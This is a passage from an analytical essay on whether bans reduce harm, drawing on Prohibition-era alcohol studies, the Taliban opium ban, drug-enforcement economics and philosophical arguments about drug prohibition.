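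Prices give another clue, because a successful ban should make alcohol scarce and expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, cites figures that the economist Irving Fisher collected at the time, in which the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent. It argues that people switched to spirits, which are easier to hide, and drank more of them than before Prohibition. If so, a researcher would overstate the fall in drinking by counting only beer and find no fall by counting only spirits. Dills and Miron add that general prices rose by about 75 percent over the same period, so the increase for spirits was about 110 percent after inflation. Even before adjusting for inflation, some sellers charged less than the pre-Prohibition price. Miron suggested that bootleggers may have kept prices down by avoiding taxes and regulations, and concluded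 that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

### Did fewer people die?

The harm from drinking is sometimes easier to count than the drinking. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, re-examined the state bans of 1900 to 1920 with a better measure of who lived under one. They used the date when enforcement began rather than the date of the law, and accounted for "dry" counties, which had already banned alcohol themselves. Suppose 60 percent of a state's people live in dry counties before the state ban starts. If the ban cuts deaths by 10 percent among everyone else, the statewide death rate falls by only about 4 percent, and a researcher who treats the whole state as newly dry will underestimate the effect.

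Law and Marks combined deaths from several alcohol-related diseases into one index and did the same for deaths from poor decisions. They found that the bans significantly reduced mortality, and data on deaths in urban areas supported the result. Dills and Miron had found almost no effect from state bans, but they studied only cirrhosis, which responds slowly, while an index that includes deaths from poor decisions can change within a year. Law and Marks's finding means the bans meet the any-reduction standard if it is applied to harm rather than drinking. The main weakness of the finding is that states chose whether to ban alcohol. If states where drinking was already becoming unpopular were quicker to pass a ban, some of the fall in deaths would have happened anyway.

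Researchers can also estimate what a ban reduced by measuring what increases after its repeal. When national Prohibition ended in 1933, some counties allowed alcohol at once while others stayed dry for years. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compares infant deaths across these counties from 1934 to 1939. Infant deaths are a useful measure because drinking during pregnancy can harm infants within months. Infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 percent in dry counties next to them, relative to dry counties whose neighbours were also dry. If repeal caused these increases, it led to 26,960 additional infant deaths, or about 4,500 a year.

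People in a dry county could drive to the wet county next door and buy a drink, so comparing the two is not a fair test of repeal. Deaths rose slightly less in the wet counties than in their dry neighbours, and someone who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that repeal did no harm. The study's design still has a weakness, because voters decided which counties became wet. If those counties also suffered more during the Depression, for example, repeal would look deadlier than it was.

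Some effects may take a lifetime to appear. *In utero and childhood exposure to alcohol and old age mortality* (2023) compares the lifespans of men born before and after their counties went dry with those of men born in other counties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) reports that the men whose mothers could not legally buy alcohol lived 0.17 years longer on average, or about two months. The records cover only men who were still alive in 1940, so they leave out anyone who died young.

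Repeal also seems to have prevented some deaths. In the first version of *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks and colleagues found that homicides fell by 14.7 percent in cities that allowed alcohol again. Deaths from accidents other than car crashes, which include poisoning by bad liquor, fell by 10.1 percent. A later version, based on new data, put the fall in these accidental deaths at 11.6 percent, and its summary no longer mentions homicide. Miron's *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999) had also linked stricter enforcement to more homicide, using national data from most of the twentieth century.

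Jacks and colleagues judged that repeal probably harmed public health in the short run, because infant deaths rose by more than poisonings fell. Their study comes closer to the net-benefit standard than the others because it counts deaths that Prohibition caused as well as deaths it prevented. It still leaves out the cost of enforcement, the people imprisoned and the pleasure that moderate drinkers lost.

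### The Afghan opium ban

Few bans have come as close to ending an activity as the Taliban's ban on opium poppy. Afghanistan used to supply about 80 percent of the world's illicit opium. The Taliban took power in August 2021 and announced the ban in April 2022, but did not enforce it until the 2023 season. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the area planted with poppy each year.

| Year | Hectares of poppy | Share of 2021 area | Share of 2022 area |
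|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 177,000 | 100% | 76% |
| 2022 | 232,000 | 131% | 100% |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 6% | 5% |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 7% | 6% |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 6% | 4% |
| 2026 | 43,300 | 24% | 19% |

From 2023 to 2025, Afghanistan's opium ban nearly met the eradication standard. UNODC calls a province "poppy-free" if it has less than 100 hectares of poppy. In 2026 cultivation more than quadrupled. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) describes farmers hiding small plots in cereal fields or behind walls, and staggering their planting to avoid detection. *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban*, by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, reports that some farmers rented remote land and that, according to people interviewed, some officials deliberately ignored the cultivation.

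A before-and-after comparison is more convincing for Afghan opium than for American alcohol. The area planted with poppy fell by 95 percent in a single season, with no earlier decline to explain it. Prices also rose from under $100 a kilogram to several times that, whereas they should have fallen if farmers had stopped because buyers no longer wanted opium. The ban therefore clearly met the any-reduction standard within Afghanistan, though nobody can say exactly how much poppy farmers would have planted without it.

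Smaller yearly changes are harder to interpret. In 2025 the poppy area fell by 20 percent, but opium production fell by 32 percent, partly because of drought. In 2026 production rose from about 300 tonnes to nearly 1,500. According to ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio* (2026), better rain helped raise the yield from 29 to about 34 kilogrammes per hectare. Without that improvement, production would have roughly quadrupled rather than quintupled.

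The Taliban dispute the latest count, saying that they destroyed 22,000 hectares in 2026 and that the true area was about half of UNODC's estimate. UNODC replies that its figures already account for the destroyed fields. In 2025, for example, the authorities cleared most of the fields they destroyed before the satellites photographed them. UNODC could not verify how much the authorities destroyed. But even if the Taliban are right, about 21,000 hectares remained, twice as much as UNODC found in 2025.

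#### Where the opium went

The ban moved the centre of Afghan poppy growing from the southwest to the northeast. In Helmand, the largest producer before the ban, the area fell from 122,045 hectares in 2022 to 142 in 2023. By 2025 Badakhshan grew more than any other province. This shift made little difference to the total. The northeast had about 2,000 more hectares in 2025 than in 2022, while the rest of the country had about 224,000 fewer, so displacement within Afghanistan offset less than 1 percent of the fall. In 2026, when the northeast held about three-quarters of the crop, displacement offset about 13 percent.

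Displacement abroad is harder to measure. Officials in India and Pakistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022, according to KabulNow (2026). Farmers there may have planted more, or officials may just have searched harder. Myanmar became the world's largest opium producer in 2023, with more than 1,000 tonnes. Amu TV (2026) puts Afghan production at about 6,200 tonnes in 2022, so Myanmar's entire output would replace only about a sixth of what Afghanistan stopped producing.

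For several years, traders sold opium they had stored before the ban, which delayed the ban's effect on drug users. Those stocks now seem to be running low. KabulNow reports that in 17 of the 19 countries with data, fewer people entered treatment for heroin in 2024. This might mean fewer people are using heroin, but it could also reflect changes in treatment services or a move to other drugs.

UNODC found signs of a move to synthetic drugs, which are harder to detect because they need no fields. By the end of 2024, police in and around Afghanistan were seizing methamphetamine about 50 percent more often than in the third quarter of 2023, as Euronews (2025) reports. More policing could explain the extra seizures, but it should also make the drug scarcer and more expensive. The price fell from between $600 and $850 a kilogram to less than $600, which suggests that supply had grown. It is less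 certain that the opium ban caused this growth. Traffickers might have expanded the methamphetamine trade anyway, and UNODC could not tell whether the extra supply came from Afghan producers or from abroad.

#### What farmers lost

In 2023, a hectare of wheat earned a farmer about $770 and a hectare of poppy about $10,000. Farmers lost less than that gap, because the ban had raised the price of opium. At the 2021 yield and a price of under $100 a kilogram, a hectare of poppy would have earned less than $4,000. The loss was still heavy, since the 2021 harvest was worth up to $680 million at those prices and UNODC put farmers' opium income in 2025 at $134 million. Only 15 percent of the families it surveyed said they had fully replaced their lost income.

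Opium sales reached $525 million in 2026, the highest since 2018 apart from 2022, according to Khaleej Times' *Taliban’s poppy ban falters* (2026). The trade had largely recovered in money terms, although it used only a quarter as much land as in 2021. Farmers may have received little of the money, since UNODC now says the figure represents traders' sales rather than farmers' income.

Mohammad Dawood, a farmer in Balkh who obeyed the poppy ban, told Khaleej Times that his children were now malnourished. UN agencies reported critical levels of child malnutrition in 10 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in 2026. Doctors at a clinic in Balkh mainly blamed falling farm incomes, but foreign governments had also cut aid, and about 4 million Afghans had returned from neighbouring countries, increasing competition for work. To estimate how much of the hunger the ban caused, researchers would need to compare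 villages that gave up poppy with similar villages that never grew it.

### One set of figures, two verdicts

In November 2025 the BBC ran the headline *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025), but in October 2026 Khaleej Times wrote that the ban was faltering. That same week the Taliban's foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, called the fight against narcotics one of his government's greatest achievements, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). He and the ban's critics could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the ban has succeeded. The area under poppy, 43,300 hectares, is a failure to anyone who expected the Taliban to end cultivation, but it is also three-quarters smaller than in 2021. Likewise, if Americans drank two-thirds as much in the late 1920s as before Prohibition, a critic can say that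 most of the drinking continued and a defender that a third of it stopped.

Evidence can settle roughly how large a reduction was once both sides agree on what to count, where and when, and on what would have happened without the ban. It already rules out the claims that National Prohibition ended drinking and that it halved cirrhosis by itself, since most of the fall in cirrhosis came earlier. It also rules out the claim that Afghan farmers simply moved their poppies from one province to another in 2023. UNODC considers it too early to judge whether the 2026 rebound will last, but more data should show this.

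No estimate can settle which standard to apply, or how much weight an Afghan farmer's lost income should have against a European's heroin addiction.

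## Can a ban reduce an activity and still increase harm?

A ban can reduce an activity and still increase total harm if the remaining acts become harmful enough. If the activity falls by 90 percent, harm per act would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it falls by 20 percent, a rise of 25 percent is enough. A ban that makes an activity more dangerous is therefore most likely to increase total harm when it barely reduces the activity. Most of the evidence concerns illegal drugs.

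### Users, uses and harm per use

In 2001 the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter split the total harm from a drug into three factors. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in a study of tobacco, uses their formula:

total harm = prevalence × intensity × harm per use

The total harm from a drug equals prevalence (the number of people who use it) times intensity (how much each of them uses on average) times harm per use, including harm to other people. This formula is true by definition. It can't predict what a ban will do, but it shows what researchers have to measure. In *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, MacCoun and Martin (2008) apply it to each type of harm separately and add the results.

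Suppose a drug has 400 light users, who each take it 20 times a year, and 600 heavy users, who each take it 70 times. Each use does 2 units of harm. A ban leads all the light users to stop but none of the heavy users, and contaminated supplies raise the harm per use to 3. The government then hands out clean needles and an overdose antidote. Harm per use falls back to 2, but half the light users start again because the drug now seems safer.

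| | No ban | Ban | Ban with safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Average uses per user | 50 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Total uses | 50,000 | 42,000 | 46,000 |
| Harm per use | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total harm | 100,000 | 126,000 | 92,000 |

The ban cuts the number of users by 40 percent but the number of uses by only 16 percent, because the people who stopped were light users. Total harm rises by 26 percent because each use becomes more harmful. A 20 percent increase in harm per use would have been enough to cancel the ban's benefit. The average number of uses per user also rises from 50 to 70, although nobody uses the drug more than before, so an analyst who looked only at averages might wrongly conclude that the ban had driven people to heavier use.

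The safety measures bring back 200 users because the three factors are not independent, but they still reduce total harm. If a drug becomes safer, more people may start using it, fewer may quit, and more of those who quit may relapse. Those who never stopped may also use more. A ban may deter people partly by making the drug more dangerous, in which case the fall in prevalence comes with greater danger to those who keep using it.

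The National Academies looked outside drug policy for evidence of how strongly people respond to a change in risk. In 1975 an economist found that American drivers drove so much less carefully in safer cars that they cancelled the benefit. Later research mostly rejected that finding. Drivers did speed more, but fewer people died overall. One 1993 study estimated that air bags reduced road deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 percent, although pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose. Most studies of schools that gave out condoms found that pupils had no more sex than before, but that condom use increased little. These cases suggest that people seldom cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, but drugs can be addictive, so a few extra users today may lead to many heavy users later.

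Some harm hardly depends on how much people use. If the government keeps the same number of drug dealers in prison after consumption halves, for instance, the harm from their imprisonment stays the same in total but doubles per use. In 1996 MacCoun, Reuter and the economist Thomas Schelling listed nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm and judged that more than half came mainly from the drugs' illegality or from enforcement. Overdose deaths and the loss of respect for arrest as a punishment each count as one item, so the list doesn't show that prohibition causes more than half of the total harm.

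### Seven goals for drug policy

When Caulkins and Reuter compared goals for drug policy in 1997, they cited figures showing cocaine use and harm moving in opposite directions. The number of Americans who reported past-month cocaine use in household surveys fell sharply, while hospital emergency room cases involving cocaine rose sharply. Both trends could be genuine, because in 1991 fewer than 4 percent of past-year cocaine users said they had sought emergency help for their drug use. Many light users could have stopped with little effect on hospitals while a small group used cocaine more dangerously.

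Household surveys miss many homeless people, who are more likely to be heavy users, and Caulkins and Reuter considered the emergency-room data a poor measure of illness. The two trends also don't show that prohibition made cocaine more harmful, since heavy users might have become sicker as they aged. But they show that officials can't assume harm is falling just because there are fewer users.

Caulkins and Reuter distinguished seven goals, three based on measures of use and four on versions of harm reduction, and worked out which programmes would best suit each goal.

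| Goal | What an official would do |
|---|---|
| Fewer users | Concentrate on light users, prevention and "soft" drugs |
| A smaller quantity consumed | Treat heavy users and use enforcement to raise prices |
| Less money spent on drugs | Treat heavy users of expensive drugs, and perhaps cut enforcement against major dealers so that prices fall |
| Less harm, after subtracting users' benefits | Ignore casual use, or perhaps even promote it |
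| Less harm to everyone | Favour treatment over enforcement |
| Less harm to non-users, ignoring harm to users | Concentrate on users who are violent, spread disease, steal to buy drugs or hurt those close to them |
| Less harm to non-users, counting harm to users as good | Favour enforcement over treatment |

Treating heavy users can reduce consumption relatively cheaply, even though few quit for good. MacCoun and Martin cite a 1994 estimate of what it would cost the United States to reduce cocaine consumption by 1 percent. Treatment would cost $34 million, domestic enforcement $246 million, intercepting smugglers $366 million and controlling production abroad $783 million. The treatment figure may be too low, since people often seek help during an unusually bad period and would have cut down anyway.

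Enforcement that raises prices helps with the first two goals but can defeat the third, because the price per dose may rise so much that users spend more in total. The last two goals both aim to protect non-users but favour different programmes because they treat users' suffering differently. An official who announces a policy of "harm reduction" without saying whose harm could therefore defend almost any programme in the table.

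Caulkins and Reuter wanted to minimise the total harm from drugs and drug control. They regarded reducing drug use as a main way to do this, but not a foolproof one. For example, prosecuting pregnant women who use drugs might persuade some to stop but frighten others away from doctors. Caulkins and Reuter also thought a government should sometimes accept more drug use if the use became much less harmful, as in the last column of the hypothetical example.

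### How prices change the harm

Prohibition makes drugs expensive. A delivery company will carry a legal one-kilogram parcel from Colombia to London for less than $150, but the price of cocaine rises by about $18,000 a kilogram between Colombia and Europe, according to *A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins, 2026). Smugglers have to use roundabout routes, and they want compensation for the risk of prison or violence. Much of the final price comes later, as each dealer in the chain adds a markup.

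High prices reduce consumption, even among addicts. In *Drug Policy and the Public Good* (2019), Babor, Caulkins and colleagues conclude that high prices also reduce damage to health, but enrich dealers, impoverish users and lead them to commit more crimes. Conversely, MacCoun and Martin suggest that a fall in price might increase consumption while reducing theft.

The size of these effects depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Demand is inelastic if this figure is between 0 and −1. Estimates for illegal drugs vary widely, but Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, took −0.5 as typical, so that a 10 percent rise in price reduces consumption by about 5 percent. If users bought 1,000 doses at $100 each, they would buy about 950 at $110. Their total spending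 would rise from $100,000 to $104,500. For small changes, the general rule is

percentage change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in price.

If the elasticity were −1.5 instead, users would buy 850 doses and spend $93,500. Tougher enforcement would then reduce both consumption and sellers' revenue.

Becker and colleagues assumed that dealers compete until their earnings just cover their costs and risks. If so, the extra $4,500 pays for concealment, bribes, lost shipments and time in prison, which benefit nobody outside the trade. Enforcement therefore draws resources into the drug business even as consumption falls.

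This makes prohibition hard to justify under the net-benefit standard. In the example, preventing one dose adds $90 to what users spend, and for very small changes the figure approaches the $100 price. The user also loses a dose worth about $100 to them. Preventing it is therefore worthwhile only if the dose would have done more than $200 of harm to other people, and spending on police and courts raises that threshold. Some doses probably do that much harm, but many do not. The $200 figure assumes that users judge well what a dose is worth to them, which is doubtful for addicts, and it depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. Demand for an addictive drug probably becomes more elastic over time, as higher prices discourage people from starting, which would make prohibition easier to justify.

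Heroin users in Australia may have been more sensitive to price than Becker and colleagues assumed. Heroin became scarce there around the end of 2000, and police may have contributed to the shortage. Its price rose, and users consumed less heroin and spent less on it, according to *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (2006). Some turned to other drugs, often only for a while. But more people entered treatment, so price was not the only influence on demand. Australia was also unusually favourable for enforcement because it is an island continent, and a few networks imported most of the heroin for its small market.

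A tax could raise the price with less waste, because the government would collect the money that smugglers now spend on evasion. Becker and colleagues argued that legalising and taxing drugs could reduce consumption more than the best-designed enforcement, as long as the police suppressed untaxed sales and legality did not make people want drugs more. Reuter, in *Is Prevalence an Appropriate Target for Drug Policy?*, expects legalisation to increase use and sees no way to predict whether the number of users would rise by 50 percent or 500 percent. If legal sale cut harm per use by two-thirds and each user took the same amount as before, a 50 percent rise in users would halve total harm, but a 500 percent rise would double it.

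### Stronger drugs and larger harvests

Prohibition also gives smugglers a reason to choose compact products. When cocaine sells for $20,000 a kilogram, a courier can carry $200,000 worth in a backpack. If one drug is fifty times as potent as another, a parcel one-fiftieth the size can supply the same number of users. Critics of prohibition call the resulting shift towards stronger drugs the "iron law of prohibition".

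Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far more potent than heroin, seems to fit this pattern. Caulkins thinks North American dealers switched from heroin to fentanyl because it suited them, not because customers asked for it. In Philadelphia, a packet of heroin had sold for $10 for thirty years. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes how the price fell to $5 at most selling points by mid-2021, as dealers replaced the heroin with fentanyl and xylazine, an animal sedative. The new mixture wore off sooner, so users bought and injected it more often. The change therefore increased both the intensity of use and the harm per use, and it undid some of the price rise that prohibition is supposed to cause to discourage use.

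It's less clear how much of this change prohibition caused. Babor and colleagues report a common view that doctors prescribed too many opioid painkillers and that later restrictions pushed some patients towards illegal heroin, which dealers increasingly mixed with fentanyl. If so, the restrictions reduced the use of one drug but increased the use of a more dangerous one. Legal companies also sell strong products, though. After some American states legalised cannabis, sellers introduced many new forms, including vapes and concentrated extracts, whereas illegal drug markets have produced few major new products since 1970. Potent products can therefore spread under a ban if they are easy to smuggle, or in a legal market if they are easy to sell.

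Another such shift, from fentanyl to nitazenes, may already be under way. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that chemists developed as painkillers about sixty years ago, but regulators never approved them because of the risk of overdose. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Laboratories have found them in Europe and North America since 2019, according to *The nitazene epidemic in Estonia* (2025). *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are turning up increasingly often in Australia and worldwide. If a campaign against fentanyl made it scarce and dealers sold nitazenes instead, the harm per use could rise again.

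Bans on wildlife products can increase harm in another way, because the main harm comes from production rather than use. Caulkins points out that production equals consumption plus seizures. Suppose poachers supply 100 tonnes of ivory a year and officials then start seizing a fifth of whatever they supply. The price rises and people buy only 90 tonnes. Poachers now need 112.5 tonnes to deliver that amount, so they kill about an eighth more elephants even though consumption has fallen. With cocaine, by contrast, a seizure that reduces consumption usually reduces the main harm, though farmers may still grow more coca to replace what the police took.

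### Having a ban and enforcing it harder

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the studies that tried to separate the effect of prohibition on drug prices from the effect of stricter enforcement. They concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above what legal sellers would probably charge. But they found little evidence that additional arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise prices further, even at the level of the trade that the police target. The studies were few and all had serious problems, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

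American history suggests the same. From 1980 to 2005, the number of people in prison or jail for drug offences rose about tenfold, while the prices of heroin and cocaine each fell by about 70 percent. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) checked whether the market had grown faster than the prison population. They thought it plausible that a cocaine seller was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, although cocaine cost only a quarter as much. These trends don't show what prices would have been with fewer arrests. Falling demand probably held prices down, and they might have fallen further. But anyone who claims that the prison boom made drugs expensive has to explain why prices fell so much.

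Modest enforcement may be enough to change how dealers work. They have to hide their business, they can't sue a partner who cheats them, and they avoid expensive equipment that police could seize. These changes don't grow in proportion to the number of arrests. Someone usually replaces a dealer who goes to prison, and in mature markets the replacement may come quickly. Police can also affect the costs of rival dealers. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, presents a model in which violent dealers impose costs on their competitors, so tougher enforcement need not raise prices.

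Enforcement abroad has even less influence on the retail price. The price in the producing country is only 1 or 2 percent of the retail price in rich countries. If a campaign against coca farmers multiplied the farm price by five, and dealers passed on only that increase, an American user would pay 4 to 8 percent more.

Tough enforcement may be more useful before a mass market forms. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a new drug has few sellers, so each arrest makes it noticeably harder to find. Enforcement might keep the market small and prices high, whereas shrinking a market that already has millions of customers would be much harder. They concede that this is difficult to test, because a drug that never became popular might have failed without tough enforcement.

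Caulkins and Reuter think that modest enforcement may bring most of the benefits of prohibition in an established market. When they wrote, American governments were spending about $40 billion a year on drug control, roughly three-quarters of it on enforcement. Reuter has argued that the United States could release half of its roughly 500,000 drug prisoners without making drugs cheaper or easier to find. No government in the United States has tried a release on this scale, so his claim remains a forecast. If he is right, the ban as a whole could pass the net-benefit standard even though half of the imprisonment failed it, as Stigler's rule about the last dollar of enforcement would imply. This evidence would not justify repealing the ban.

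Paoli and Reuter (2026), in *The policy construction of illegal markets*, compare nine kinds of illegal market, including guns, counterfeit goods and wildlife, and extend this argument to other trades. Where many people want a product, control rarely reduces the activity much unless a government uses draconian methods. They recommend judging other bans by total harm as well. But Caulkins cautions against treating drugs as typical, since many illegal markets involve little violence and few prisoners.

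### Did a shortage of fentanyl save lives?

The latest evidence on overdoses supports the view that reducing drug use is the main way to reduce harm. Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs in the United States rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years and reached 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, attribute much of the fall to disrupted supply, possibly because the Chinese government acted against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl.

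The researchers had no direct record of the drug supply, so they combined government data with posts on Reddit, where users began mentioning shortages far more often in mid-2023, at about the time deaths started to fall in the United States. Deaths began falling around the same time in Canada, which had relied more on public-health measures such as supervised places to take drugs. Caulkins called the parallel "really striking" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A cause that affected both countries would explain it more easily than a change in American policing or treatment.

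The Cato Institute gives more weight to safer habits and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, though it accepts that a temporary shortage may have contributed. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes another possibility, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Each of these explanations could account for the Canadian figures only if it took effect in both countries at about the same time. That may have happened, and several causes may have worked together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know whether deaths fell most where fentanyl became scarcest or where naloxone spread fastest.

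If the shortage was the main cause, the episode is evidence against the view that attacks on supply only make drugs more dangerous. A shortage can reduce all three factors at once if some people stop using, others use less and dealers dilute what they sell. But the episode wouldn't justify mass imprisonment, because the disruption probably began with chemical suppliers abroad.

The quantity of cocaine consumed in the United States fell by more than half between 2006 and 2010, according to Babor and colleagues, while the number of frequent users fell by only 20 percent. If frequent users accounted for nearly all consumption, their average consumption must have fallen by more than a third. Overdose deaths and treatment admissions also fell. The likely causes include reduced production in Colombia, violence and a crackdown in Mexico, and controls on chemicals, but nobody has established how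 much each contributed.

Such successes may not last. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* says that earlier interruptions to heroin and cocaine supplies were temporary and that similar efforts elsewhere did not have the same effect. A brief shortage can still save lives, but a government that expects permanent gains needs to know why the shortage happened and whether dealers can find another supplier or another drug.

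### Harms with no common unit

Babor and colleagues accept that most of the harm from illegal markets, such as violence and corruption, comes from efforts to suppress drugs. They still think that the benefits of lower use "may well override" this harm, and they favour reforming prohibition over ending it. Alcohol and tobacco support their caution. These drugs do at least as much total harm as heroin and cocaine, partly because legal sale makes them so common. Many cigarettes and drinks that each do a little harm can together do more harm than a smaller number of dangerous injections.

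Showing that a ban's benefits outweigh its harms requires adding up deaths, addiction, theft, imprisonment and much else. Caulkins and Reuter doubted that this was possible even with perfect data, and asked what unit could measure both battered children and burglaries. Economists can put a value on addiction by estimating how many years of healthy life it takes away. Reuter finds it much harder to value the resentment a policy causes when Black Americans see it as directed against them, and he considers a single total for such different harms unpersuasive.

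Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If a change in policy reduces every type of harm, total harm falls however anyone weighs them. If some types increase and others decrease, an analyst can still work out which weights would reverse the verdict. Suppose a ban prevents 100 overdose deaths and causes 2,000 burglaries. It does more good than harm if one death is worse than 20 burglaries, which hardly anyone would deny. If it instead prevents 100 cases of addiction and puts 200 people in prison for a year, the verdict depends on whether one case of addiction is worse than two years of imprisonment.

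## Which costs and benefits belong in the reckoning?

People who agree that a ban should be worth its costs often disagree about what counts as a cost. In the first worked example, the ban narrowly failed the net-benefit standard, with a total of 10,200 units against 10,000 without it. Suppose that the person who commits each act bears 6 of its original 10 units of harm and all 5 units that the ban adds. Suppose also that the 3,000 units of enforcement cost and ban-created harm consist of 1,000 in public spending, 1,200 in harm to offenders and their families, and 800 in violence abroad. Leaving out a single entry can then change whether the ban meets the standard.

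| What the analyst counts | No ban | Ban | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 10,200 | Fails |
| Everything except forgone enjoyment | 10,000 | 9,000 | Passes |
| Everything except harm people do to themselves | 4,000 | 5,800 | Fails |
| Everything except harm to offenders and their families | 10,000 | 9,000 | Passes |
| Everything except harm abroad | 10,000 | 9,400 | Passes |

The net-benefit standard is therefore several standards, and choosing among them requires a moral argument. In the 2005 book *The Legalization of Drugs*, for example, the philosopher Peter de Marneffe argued for keeping some drugs illegal, and fellow philosopher Douglas Husak argued against punishing people who use them.

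### De Marneffe's case for prohibition

In *An Argument for Drug Prohibition* (2005), his opening chapter, de Marneffe held that there is only one good reason to prohibit drugs, which is that some people will be worse off if drugs are legal. His main example was heroin, and his argument has five steps:

1. If heroin were legal, it would be cheaper and easier to get, so more people would abuse it.
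2. Heroin gives intense pleasure but saps some users' motivation. Some parents would neglect their children, and some adolescents would lose opportunities that they could not easily regain.
3. A policy that limits people's liberty violates their rights only if it burdens someone substantially more than the worst-off person would be burdened without it.
4. If penalties are gradual and proportionate, no offender bears a burden that much worse than such an adolescent's.
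5. The government may therefore ban the manufacture and sale of heroin.

De Marneffe counted only "independent harms" in a ban's favour, meaning those that a drug would cause even if it were legal. Suppose heroin kills 1,000 people a year under a ban and would kill 700 if it were legal and clean. Of the 1,000 deaths, 600 happen because dealers sold contaminated doses. A politician who uses the 1,000 deaths to justify the ban is mostly citing deaths that the ban causes. The ban does reduce independent deaths from 700 to 400, so de Marneffe could credit it with saving 300 lives, but a full count would also set the 600 deaths it causes against it.

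Step 3, which de Marneffe called the burdens principle, is the weakest. It compares one person's burden with another's, regardless of how many people bear each. Suppose 1,000 adolescents would each lose 100 units of well-being if heroin were legal, while a million adults would each lose 1 unit of enjoyment if it were banned. The losses total 100,000 units without the ban and 1,000,000 with it, so the ban does more harm overall. De Marneffe would compare 100 with 1 and allow the ban, even if it protected only one adolescent. Hawk, in a review of *The Legalization of Drugs*, objected that this lets one person's interests override those of a whole society.

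The burdens principle can also forbid a ban that does much good. If one heroin dealer received a sentence that imposed a burden of 300 units, the ban would violate that dealer's rights even if it protected all 1,000 adolescents. De Marneffe's argument therefore depends on penalties being mild.

Grill (2007), also reviewing *The Legalization of Drugs*, found it unclear whether the principle compares what happens to people or the risks they face. If it compares risks, and each adolescent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 units, the expected loss is 0.1 units, less than an adult's certain loss of 1, so the principle would favour legalisation. For an adolescent whose risk is 1 in 20, the expected loss is 5 units, and the principle would favour the ban again. De Marneffe was thinking mainly of adolescents at high risk, especially those without the money or talent to recover from a lost decade.

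The Mises Review's *The Legalization of Drugs, by Douglas Husak and Peter de Marneffe* (2005), a libertarian critique, used alcohol as a counterexample to de Marneffe's argument. Alcohol ruins some lives, yet most people think Prohibition restricted liberty too much. De Marneffe accepted that his argument might justify banning alcohol as well. His position is consistent, but it will persuade few people who already think Prohibition went too far.

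Someone can share de Marneffe's concern for the worst-off and still consider everyone else by giving severe losses extra weight. In the heroin example, the ban would be justified if a unit of an adolescent's loss counted for more than ten units of adult enjoyment. The number of people affected would then matter, as would evidence about that number. Husak cited long-term studies in which drug use devastated a small number of adolescents but left most relatively unaffected as adults.

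### The user's enjoyment

Economists usually assume that people buy things because they expect to be better off. *Government Policy Toward Illegal Drugs* (Miron, 2011) applied this assumption to drugs. Rational users have already considered the risks of addiction and illness, so a ban that stops them makes them worse off. For such users, the fall in consumption that prohibitionists count as a success is a cost of the ban.

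American regulators faced the same question over tobacco. When the FDA proposed in 2014 to extend its authority to more tobacco products, it estimated the health benefits, then cut them by 70 percent to allow for the welfare people would lose by quitting or never starting. Critics at the University of California, San Francisco, objected in a formal comment (UCSF, 2014) that the agency had given no empirical justification for so large a discount. If a rule's health benefits were worth $100 million and compliance cost $40 million, the discount would turn a net gain of $60 million into a net loss of $10 million.

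A group of economists quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argued that almost none of this "lost pleasure" should count. Many smokers regret having started and now smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal. They may be willing to pay a lot for a cigarette, but part of what they are buying is relief from withdrawal that cigarettes caused. This is a good reason to discount the enjoyment of addicted smokers, but it does not apply to someone who takes a drug a few times a year and has no trouble stopping.

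In the worked example, if an analyst left out just a quarter of the forgone enjoyment, the ban's total would fall to 9,900 and the ban would pass.

### Harm people do to themselves

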